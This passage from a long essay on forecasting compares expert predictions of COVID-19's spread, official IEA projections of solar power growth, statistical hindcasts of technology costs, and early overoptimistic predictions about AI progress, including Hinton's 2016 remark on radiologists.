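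Recchia and colleagues recruited the survey's 140 experts through social media. They included statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Deaths by December also depended on an autumn wave and on how governments responded to it, which nobody could have predicted from the curve in April. Forecasts made earlier in the spring were no better. Recchia and colleagues describe a German survey from mid-March. Deaths passed its median forecast for the whole year 16 days later. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from the same month, health workers forecast better than other people, but both groups greatly underestimated the pandemic's size.

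Specialists also had trouble with much shorter forecasts. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of American modellers of infectious disease, taken between 18 February and 11 May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, 15 to 22 in any one week. Early each week they forecast the number of confirmed American cases by Sunday, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into a pooled forecast. In the first four surveys, the median of the pooled forecast was on average 51% below the eventual count. When cases double every three days, a forecast that low is about three days behind.

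In the remaining nine surveys the average difference was only 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich had begun to send the modellers feedback on their earlier forecasts, which may have helped. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and one of the worst misses came in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March. The pooled forecast put an 80% probability on a total between 7,061 and 24,180 cases by 22 March, but the count reached 33,404. A week later it was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 modellers had considered possible.

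The pooled 90% ranges contained the outcome in all 13 weeks, though McAndrew and Reich suspect they were too wide. Pooling helped because individual modellers disagreed widely. In the first five surveys, the typical modeller's case forecast scored worse than a rule that spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures anyone had proposed.

The same modellers judged the eventual scale better. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual total was 336,802. In late March, federal officials were relying on a computer model whose forecast was far lower, at 81,000 deaths, with the outbreak over by early August. The modellers could hardly have reached their figures from the death count alone, but they also knew roughly how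 contagious and deadly the virus was and how many people had no immunity to it.

No kind of forecaster was consistently the most accurate. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, two comparisons of short-term COVID-19 forecasts in Europe found that people did better than models on cases and worse on deaths. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, the median forecast in early May was 197,000 American deaths by the end of 2020. The modellers' median was 256,000, which was closer to the outcome.

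### The smoke-filled room

Falkovich took his title from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had male students fill in a questionnaire in a room while smoke began to flow in through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% reported it when they sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who noticed the smoke and kept writing.

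Latané and Darley also put students together in threes, without confederates. Someone reported the smoke in 38% of these groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups, since the chance of all three failing to report it is 0.25³, or under 2%. Many of those who stayed explained the smoke as something harmless, such as steam. Each had seen the others looking calm and concluded that there was no emergency. The samples were small, and the 10% figure was one student out of ten.

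Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. Falkovich applied this argument to the virus. He thought most people were waiting for social permission to prepare, and he offered to be the first to stand up.

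The comparison helps to explain why people with the same news reacted so differently, but it is only an analogy. The students could see the smoke and had to decide what it meant, whereas most people in February 2020 knew of the outbreak only through reports. Those people may have stayed calm because they reasonably judged that specialists knew more than they did. In the experiment, the other people in the room knew no more than the student.

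### Forecasts that change behaviour

Many forecasts made in March helped to prevent the growth they predicted, because growth slowed once people stayed at home. The futurist Bryan Alexander reproduced one by the biologist Liz Specht, who extrapolated the growth in American cases, assuming nothing slowed it. She expected 1 million cases by the end of April and 2 million by 7 May. Hospital beds would run out around 16 May if 5% of patients needed one, or around 22 May if 2.5% did.

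The United States passed 1 million recorded cases at the end of April but did not reach 2 million until June, and its hospitals as a whole did not run out of beds. This neither refutes nor confirms Specht's forecast, because the condition it depended on no longer held.

A fairer test is to make a separate forecast for each possible decision and score the one for the decision that was taken. McAndrew and Reich did this in May, when they asked the modellers how many cases a day Texas would report in mid-June. The pooled forecast was 1,358 if the state continued to loosen its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas continued to loosen them, and the first forecast was off by 23%, compared with 54% for the second.

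Reassuring forecasts can undermine themselves in the same way. If people believe that a virus will go away, they take fewer precautions and it spreads further. The effect of a forecast on behaviour therefore cannot excuse the predictions that turned out too low. Vallance said on 17 March that fewer than 20,000 British deaths would be a good outcome. By October 2021 the total was almost 138,000, according to McKee (2021), in *Following the science,” but was it the right science?*

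Sceptics could also point to a poor record of epidemic forecasting. In their 2020 paper *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner attributed the failures to poor data and wrong assumptions, among other things. Earlier alarms had often been exaggerated. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts presented as best cases, four were still too high. In 2009, British planners prepared for a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and fewer than 500 people died. A reader replying to Falkovich's post noted that early estimates of swine flu's death rate had been much too high. Someone who had discounted every such warning since 2003 would have been right several times before being badly wrong in 2020.

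### Why the response was late

Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cites modelling in which the earlier start prevents about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Like a forecast, this estimate of what would have happened depends on the modellers' assumptions about people's behaviour.

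Misjudging growth explains part of the delay. The American modellers' early forecasts were too low even a few days ahead, and comparisons with seasonal flu show that some journalists were thinking about the current total instead of how fast it was growing. The exponential growth bias measured in the laboratory studies is a less convincing explanation for the British advisers. They had worked with doubling times since early February and did the arithmetic correctly, but in March they used a doubling time that was too long.

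They made that mistake partly because they had little data. Few people could get a test, and many infections caused no symptoms. Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023), in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, calculated that American counties with a single reported case by 16 March already had a 71% chance, on average, of an undetected epidemic. McAndrew and Reich's modellers knew that testing missed most infections, but their median estimates of the share detected ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later estimates put the share as low as 0.1% in early March. The Inquiry found that poor testing and surveillance prevented British decision makers from knowing how far the virus had spread. Hallett acknowledged, as quoted in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, that ministers worked under extreme pressure and at first without access to data.

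Deference to authority had mixed effects. According to The Independent, two committees of MPs concluded in 2021 that British ministers had failed to question their scientific advisers, which led to "groupthink" and neglect of the stricter methods used in East Asia. The MPs also thought the advisers had relied too much on models, according to Research Professional News' *Lack of adequate data and over-reliance on mathematical models*. In the United States, more deference to some officials would have helped, since two weeks after Messonnier's warning Trump was still predicting that the virus would disappear. Experts disagreed with each other and with politicians, so people who wanted to trust the experts still had to choose whom to believe.

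Thin data in mid-February were a good reason to doubt that a pandemic was certain, but a weaker excuse for not preparing for one. A reader of Falkovich's post noted that Metaculus put the chance of the virus spreading to billions of people at 19%. A risk that large justified buying tests and protective equipment even if a pandemic was unlikely. By the end of February, case counts outside China gave much stronger grounds for urgency, and later delays were due less to thin data than to false confidence and a reluctance to act before others did. Waiting for better figures was also dangerous, because infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week.

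## Official forecasts of solar power

Most forecasters of solar power underestimated its growth, even though they had decades of data, while pandemic forecasters had only a few weeks of unreliable data on a new virus. The best-known case is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments set up after the oil crisis of 1973. Each year it publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, a set of scenarios for the world's energy supply over the coming decades, which governments and companies use for planning. For years its main scenario showed annual additions of solar power levelling off while actual additions kept rising. In 2026 additions fell, and many forecasters had overestimated them.

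### Projections that levelled off

Solar capacity is the power that all the world's solar panels could produce in full sunlight, measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Additions are the capacity installed in a single year. If additions stay constant, capacity grows linearly.

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a graph, now famous among energy analysts, that compares the solar capacity additions the IEA projected in successive Outlooks with actual additions. Actual additions climb steeply, while the projections branch off almost horizontally. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook* that the IEA's New Policies Scenario had additions staying at about their current level. A year later additions had risen, so the IEA started from the new level and projected another nearly flat line.

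CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) reported that the IEA had raised its projection of solar capacity in every edition of the *World Energy Outlook* since 2006, but each time still expected growth to slow from about 2020, "for no obvious reason". The article predicted that the next edition would raise the figure again.

The table shows how large an error this kind of projection produces. It uses capacity figures from IEA PVPS (2026), an IEA research programme on solar power. The third column is a simplified version of the IEA's method, not its published projections, and assumes that each of the next five years adds as much capacity as the latest year. The fourth column assumes that capacity grows by the latest year's percentage in each of those five years.

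| Starting year | Capacity (GW) | Five years later, constant additions | Five years later, constant percentage growth | Actual capacity five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 72 | 227 | 1,202 | 308 |
| 2013 | 140 | 330 | 682 | 520 |
| 2015 | 231 | 486 | 804 | 780 |
| 2017 | 411 | 926 | 1,739 | 1,202 |
| 2019 | 634 | 1,204 | 1,708 | 2,276 |

The flat-line forecast was too low every time, by 23% to 47%. The exponential forecast was closer in three rows out of five, but it was nearly four times too high for 2016 because capacity had grown by an exceptional 76% in 2011. Solar capacity grew much faster than a straight line and usually more slowly than a strict exponential. Analysts therefore had some reason to distrust the exponential, but the IEA should have changed its method after repeatedly erring in the same direction.

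Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed all the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the IEA projected total energy demand fairly accurately but greatly underestimated solar power. They are not neutral observers. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reports Breyer's complaint of "serious errors" in the IEA's figures, and the university's own research projects solar supplying 69% of the world's primary energy. Still, anyone can check old projections against recorded additions, and Hoekstra's comparison supports the same conclusion.

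The IEA eventually became much more optimistic. In its 2024 Outlook, it projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030 and that solar would be the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA responds to such criticism by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its New Policies Scenario, which it renamed the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019, describes what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had adopted or announced. If governments later do more for solar power, more capacity will be added than in the scenario, even if the IEA's modelling was sound. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke accepts the distinction but argues that a scenario must be plausible to be useful in practice.

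The reply has some merit, because policies did change. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many governments strengthened their support for renewable energy, and the IEA responded with its largest upward revision ever, according to its *Energy security concerns and new policies lead to largest ever upward revision*. A scenario that leaves out future policies will tend to be too low for any technology that governments increasingly favour. However, the IEA calls the five-year outlook it revised a forecast, so it cannot explain that outlook's earlier shortfall by saying that it was only describing a scenario.

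The 2022 Outlook's net-zero scenario is a better test because it wasn't restricted to stated policies. It assumed whatever measures would achieve net-zero emissions by 2050. If stated policies were the only thing holding the projections down, solar should have grown far faster in this scenario. But Lopez and colleagues report that additions in it peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. The IEA now puts actual additions in 2025 at 634 GW, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026), a Norwegian summary of recent solar forecasts. The world therefore came close to the scenario's peak 15 years early, under the policies governments actually had.

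This suggests that assumptions about technology, as well as policy, kept the figures low. It does not prove that the scenario was wrong, since a world could reach net zero with less solar and more of something else. Lopez and colleagues point to two technology assumptions that may have contributed. The IEA made little use of fuels produced with solar electricity, and its model apparently included only large batteries, not those in homes and cars. Both choices make it harder to use electricity that is generated mostly around midday.

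### Testing extrapolation on 53 technologies

The failure of flat projections for solar power does not show that extending curves works in general. People discuss solar power because its price kept falling, so a fair test has to include technologies chosen for other reasons. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the past costs of 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and sources of energy. They then ran hindcasts, which are forecasts of past data that use only what was known earlier.

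They tested a generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with some random variation. Gordon Moore's best-known prediction was that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years.

Farmer and Lafond assume that the natural logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by μ plus a random shock. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how much the yearly change typically varies. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. After a shock that raises the cost, the cost tends to fall from its new, higher level rather than return to its old trend line.

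The forecast for T years ahead is the latest value of y plus T times the average of the last m yearly changes. This average depends only on the first and last values in the period, since everything in between cancels out. If the changes are independent of one another, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (T + T²/m).

The first term, T, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with a variance of K², and because the shocks have lasting effects, their variances add up. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m past changes, so it has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by T multiplies that variance by T². For a forecast ten years ahead from five past changes, the bracket equals 10 + 20, so error in the estimated drift contributes twice as much variance as future shocks. With 33 past changes, the bracket equals 10 + 3.

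Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K of its technology to put steady and erratic technologies on the same scale. They also allowed for the uncertainty in K when there are few data. For most of the tests, they used only five past changes to make as many forecasts as possible. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size.

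They explain the difference by autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good or bad year to precede another of the same kind. Independent shocks often cancel out, whereas autocorrelated shocks reinforce one another. In the extended model, the shock in any year is a new random disturbance plus θ times the previous year's disturbance. The variance then becomes

K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (T + T²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

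When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A θ of 0.63 nearly doubles the variance at long horizons, which is about the increase needed to match the errors. Farmer and Lafond chose this value because it matched the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and it also gave the right overall distribution of errors. When they estimated θ from the technologies' own cost records, they got only 0.25, which was too low to account for the errors. They acknowledge they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified.

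Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards too much or too little progress. Over longer horizons, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, though there were fewer data. Using more past data made the forecasts better, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record and dropped the other 13, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear power. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies belonged in which group. The hindcasts therefore show that a technology with falling costs usually keeps improving at a similar rate, but they are weaker evidence about whether a new technology will improve at all. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various data made little difference to their basic results.

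### The chance that solar panels would not get cheaper

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of panels to forecast the price in 2030, 17 years ahead. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and used the θ of 0.63 from the hindcasts.

The expected change in the logarithm of the price is 17 × −0.10, or −1.7. This corresponds to a price of 0.82 × e^−1.7, about $0.15 a watt. For the price not to fall at all, the outcome would have to lie 1.7 above the forecast on the logarithmic scale. How likely this is depends on the size of the errors:

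| Step | Independent shocks | Autocorrelated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance divided by K² | 25.8 | 47.4 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast error | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Distance from forecast to no price fall | 2.2 standard deviations | 1.65 standard deviations |
| Probability of no price fall by 2030 | 1.3% | 5.0% |

The last figure agrees with the roughly 5% stated by Farmer and Lafond. Autocorrelation makes a reversal about four times as likely but doesn't change the central forecast. Prices within two standard deviations of that forecast range from 2 cents to $1.18. The method gives good reason to expect cheaper panels but is much less informative about how cheap they will be.

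For 2026, the same calculation gives a central forecast of about 22 cents a watt in 2013 prices. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) puts the average European price of one common type of panel at €0.114 a watt in September. The median American price in October was $0.385, roughly three times as much, which implies a European price of about 13 cents. Both figures would be lower in 2013 prices, so European panels were cheaper than forecast. American prices had risen by 35% in three months, as the country prepared to introduce a tariff and a minimum import price of $0.38. At solar's historical rate of improvement, prices take about 11 years to fall by a factor of three, so trade policy can affect local prices as much as a decade of technical change.

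### Wright's law

Moore's law, in this general sense, relates cost to time, while Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates cost to experience. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A product that becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling goes from $100 to $80, then $64, then about $51, whether the three doublings take three years or thirty. The law can be written as y = y₀ + ωx, where y is the logarithm of unit cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω, normally negative, measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative production.

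Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by r a year, the yearly drift in Moore's law is ω × r, where ω is the exponent in Wright's law.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested how well the two laws would have predicted past costs for 51 products and technologies. The laws performed about equally well, as they had in an earlier comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues, although a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law far better. Lafond and colleagues attribute the similar results to the smooth exponential growth of production in most of their data, which leads the two laws to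 make similar predictions. Their test also favored Wright's law by assuming that future production was known, whereas anyone using it to forecast solar prices must first predict how many panels people will buy.

Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting the price in a given year if things go on as before. Wright's law would be more useful to a government that wants to know whether subsidising a technology will make it cheaper, but only if increased production causes costs to fall. The correlation alone does not establish this, because lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, as measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

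If the relationship in Wright's law is causal, so that producing more panels makes them cheaper, circular reasoning can make a low forecast of solar additions appear justified. A modeller who assumes that few people will buy panels will calculate that panels will stay expensive, and will then have a good reason to expect few buyers.

### Coal and nuclear power

Not every energy source becomes cheaper. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond note that coal costs about what it did in 1890. Extending this flat trend would have given a fairly good forecast, so coal is not a counterexample to trend extrapolation.

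The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar panels had their first practical use two years later, on the satellite Vanguard I. Both were promising new ways to produce electricity, but neither yet had a cost trend to extrapolate. Solar panels then became more than 2,000 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States varied widely but generally rose by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who reasoned that new technologies get cheaper would have been right about solar power but wrong about nuclear power.

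Experts also misjudged nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite an analysis by Mark Cooper which found that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. These forecasters were too optimistic, whereas the IEA was too pessimistic about solar power, but both could have learned from their past errors. Extrapolating from nuclear power's actual costs would at least have reflected their rise, although Farmer and Lafond did not include nuclear power in their hindcasts.

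The sources do not establish why the prices of solar and nuclear power followed such different trends. Part of the explanation may be that factories make solar panels in huge numbers, whereas nuclear plants are large construction projects. Farmer and Lafond also point out that the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer has raised the price of both coal and nuclear electricity. Price data alone cannot show whether an industry has become less efficient or has had to meet higher standards.

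### The fall in 2026

Growth in solar power additions was already slowing before the fall that the IEA expects in 2026. According to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe, additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. On those figures, another year of 12% growth would bring additions to about 740 GW in 2026. In *Renewables 2026*, the IEA instead expects 547 GW, down from its figure of 634 GW for 2025. Øvrebø notes that this would be the first fall in over a decade. Organisations count solar capacity differently, so changes over time should be measured using one organisation's figures.

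China is the main reason. Its solar developers used to receive fixed payments for their electricity, but in June 2025 the government made new projects compete in auctions and sell at market prices. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* reports that China installed 378 GW in 2025, 237 GW of it in the first five months. The rush increased the total for 2025 and left fewer projects for 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that China's additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier.

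The new rules exposed developers to low midday prices, from which fixed payments had protected them. The growth of solar power had itself lowered these prices. Panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, so as their number increases, the midday price falls and grid operators have to switch some of them off. Joule Post reports that midday prices have collapsed in the Chinese provinces with the most solar power, and that developers are postponing projects whose expected returns are now too low.

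The research company BloombergNEF was slow to recognise the size of the fall. Joule Post lists its successive forecasts for 2026:

| Date of forecast | Chinese additions in 2026 (GW) | World additions in 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 341 | 649 |
| August 2026 | about 311 | 649 |
| October 2026 | 271 | 584 |
| 30 November 2026 | 243 | 556 |

BloombergNEF cut its solar forecast for China three times and its world forecast twice, and both world cuts came in the last few months of the forecast year. Its solar specialist Jenny Chase and her colleagues wrote that most analysts had seriously underestimated solar growth for nearly two decades, and that in 2026 forecasts proved too optimistic. Analysts may have overcorrected for their earlier errors, but the reform was also new, and nobody had good data on how developers would respond.

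Other forecasters did expect a fall. Kumar reports in *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* that S&P Global predicted one in its outlook for the year. China's solar industry association expected Chinese additions to drop from 315 GW to between 180 and 240 GW, using a counting method that gives lower totals. In June, SolarPower Europe forecast a worldwide fall of 8%, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. Even that total now looks too high. These forecasters could use the date of a reform and the rush that preceded it, neither of which appeared in the long-term curve.

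### Extending a cost trend and extending an adoption trend

Although additions fell, the downward trend in costs has held so far. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026), using figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, reports that the cost of building large solar projects fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year and is now 88% lower than in 2010. That is an average fall of about 13% a year.

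Farmer and Lafond's paper extrapolates both the price of solar panels and their adoption. The price forecast has done well. In an appendix, they also calculated that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if its growth continued. But pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. The adoption extrapolation will miss by a wide margin, even though solar grew faster than the IEA had projected.

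Adoption is harder to extrapolate than cost because it faces limits that don't affect cost in the same way. People only need as much electricity as they can use or store, and each new panel reduces the value of the midday power from all the others. Grids take years to expand. China accounted for more than half of all installations in 2025, so a single decision by its government could change the world total. Panel prices depend more on what manufacturers around the world have learned, which they retain when sales fall. Prices can even drop further for a while, as they did in Europe when distributors sold off stock from cancelled projects, but such discounts are not technical progress.

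In the longer run, slower adoption may also slow the fall in costs. Moore's law implies that panel prices will keep falling by about 10% a year regardless of sales, while Wright's law implies a slowdown. World capacity nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024. The IEA expects additions of 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). At that pace, the roughly 2,900 GW in place at the end of 2025 would take almost five years to double. If each doubling reduced costs by 20%, the yearly fall would shrink from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. The two laws have been difficult to tell apart because production grew so steadily, but the next few years should provide a better test.

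The IEA again forecasts roughly flat solar additions for the rest of the decade, with 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. The IEA's past underestimates give some reason to suspect another. But forecasters can now name the causes of the slowdown, including low midday prices, overloaded grids and the end of fixed payments in China, whereas critics of the earlier Outlooks could find no obvious reason for the slowdowns forecast then. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who were among those critics, expected additions to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. To get there, additions would now have to almost double from their 2026 level within four years. Cheap batteries could make that possible by moving midday power into the evening, but we can't tell from the past growth of solar power how quickly people will install batteries.

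## Predictions of fast AI progress that failed

The best-known early forecasts of AI were much too high, unlike official forecasts of solar power, which were mostly too low. Several founders of the field predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades. Companies expected too much of AI again in the 1980s, and more recent predictions about radiologists and self-driving cars did not come true by the dates given. Sceptics cite this record as a reason to discount new forecasts.

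### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four predictions in a 1957 lecture (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Simon, who gave the lecture, admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". His examples included one that proved theorems, one that learned to tell the letters O and A apart, and several that could play chess at a rudimentary level.

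The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers now also discover and prove important theorems, but this came more than half a century late. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to score. A judge whom Simon considered competent already found a computer's music "aesthetically interesting" in 1957, and there is no agreed way to count theories in psychology.

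In emails with Rapaport a year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Computers achieved what he had predicted in chess, but they took four times as long as he had forecast.

Another of Simon's predictions is often quoted without its context, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which traced early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, and to be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of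 organisations. His bold forecast about capability was badly wrong by 1980, but his milder one about jobs was much closer.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his expected date back 16 years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". It was not solved by the 1990s. People often attribute an even bolder prediction to him, which he may not have made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was unreliable in other ways. It called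 Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot named Shakey as fit to explore the moon alone, though Shakey could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Minsky later recalled thinking that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky's 1967 prediction also failed, so sceptics do not need the disputed quotation.

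### How many experts agreed

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts commonly exaggerate it. Most early publications in the field gave no dates, so the surviving predictions may come mainly from optimists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022.

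Some well-informed people argued against the optimists at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him his picture was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed computer could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

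Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a more specific reason for doubt at the same discussion. He thought recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI. Shannon also warned in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate technology along a straight line and so underestimate future progress. He still thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, because nobody yet knew how to build them.

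The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser finds his arguments largely correct. Muehlhauser was less impressed by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who had argued in 1961 that a theorem in mathematical logic made machine intelligence impossible, whereas Dreyfus had identified weaknesses in particular programs. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with the sceptics if he had studied the question for 40 hours at the time, but might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours spent mostly talking to them. He acknowledges that he cannot be sure, since he read Dreyfus with hindsight.

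### Expert systems and the AI winters

As results fell short, governments cut funding. In 1966 an American committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its translation projects. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians call such periods of low funding and interest "AI winters", which are commonly dated to 1974–80 and 1987–2000. These dates are disputed, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975–85 as boom years.

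Experts also became more careful. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

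R1 worked and saved money, so the boom had a real basis, but enthusiasts wrongly expected similar success in many other kinds of work. They imagined a medical system that combined the knowledge of many specialists and diagnosed better than any doctor. In 1984, *Fortune* magazine judged such a system to be "years and years away". Some AI researchers also publicly opposed the hype. In a panel discussion that year, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high.

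### Radiologists and self-driving cars

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised people to stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than humans within five years, or ten at most.

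Radiologists are still in demand, and their average salary in the US was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 (Gans, *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*). The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*), but they do a different job from the doctors Hinton was talking about.

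These figures show that Hinton was wrong about the effect on jobs. They are weaker evidence about capability, because demand for scans has risen as the population ages, so hospitals could need more radiologists even if AI read many scans well. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some that draft interpretations or suggest diagnoses. Gans argues that AI has done well where developers made the effort and had clean data, but that such cases are a minority. Hinton's claim about capability has therefore come true for parts of the job at most.

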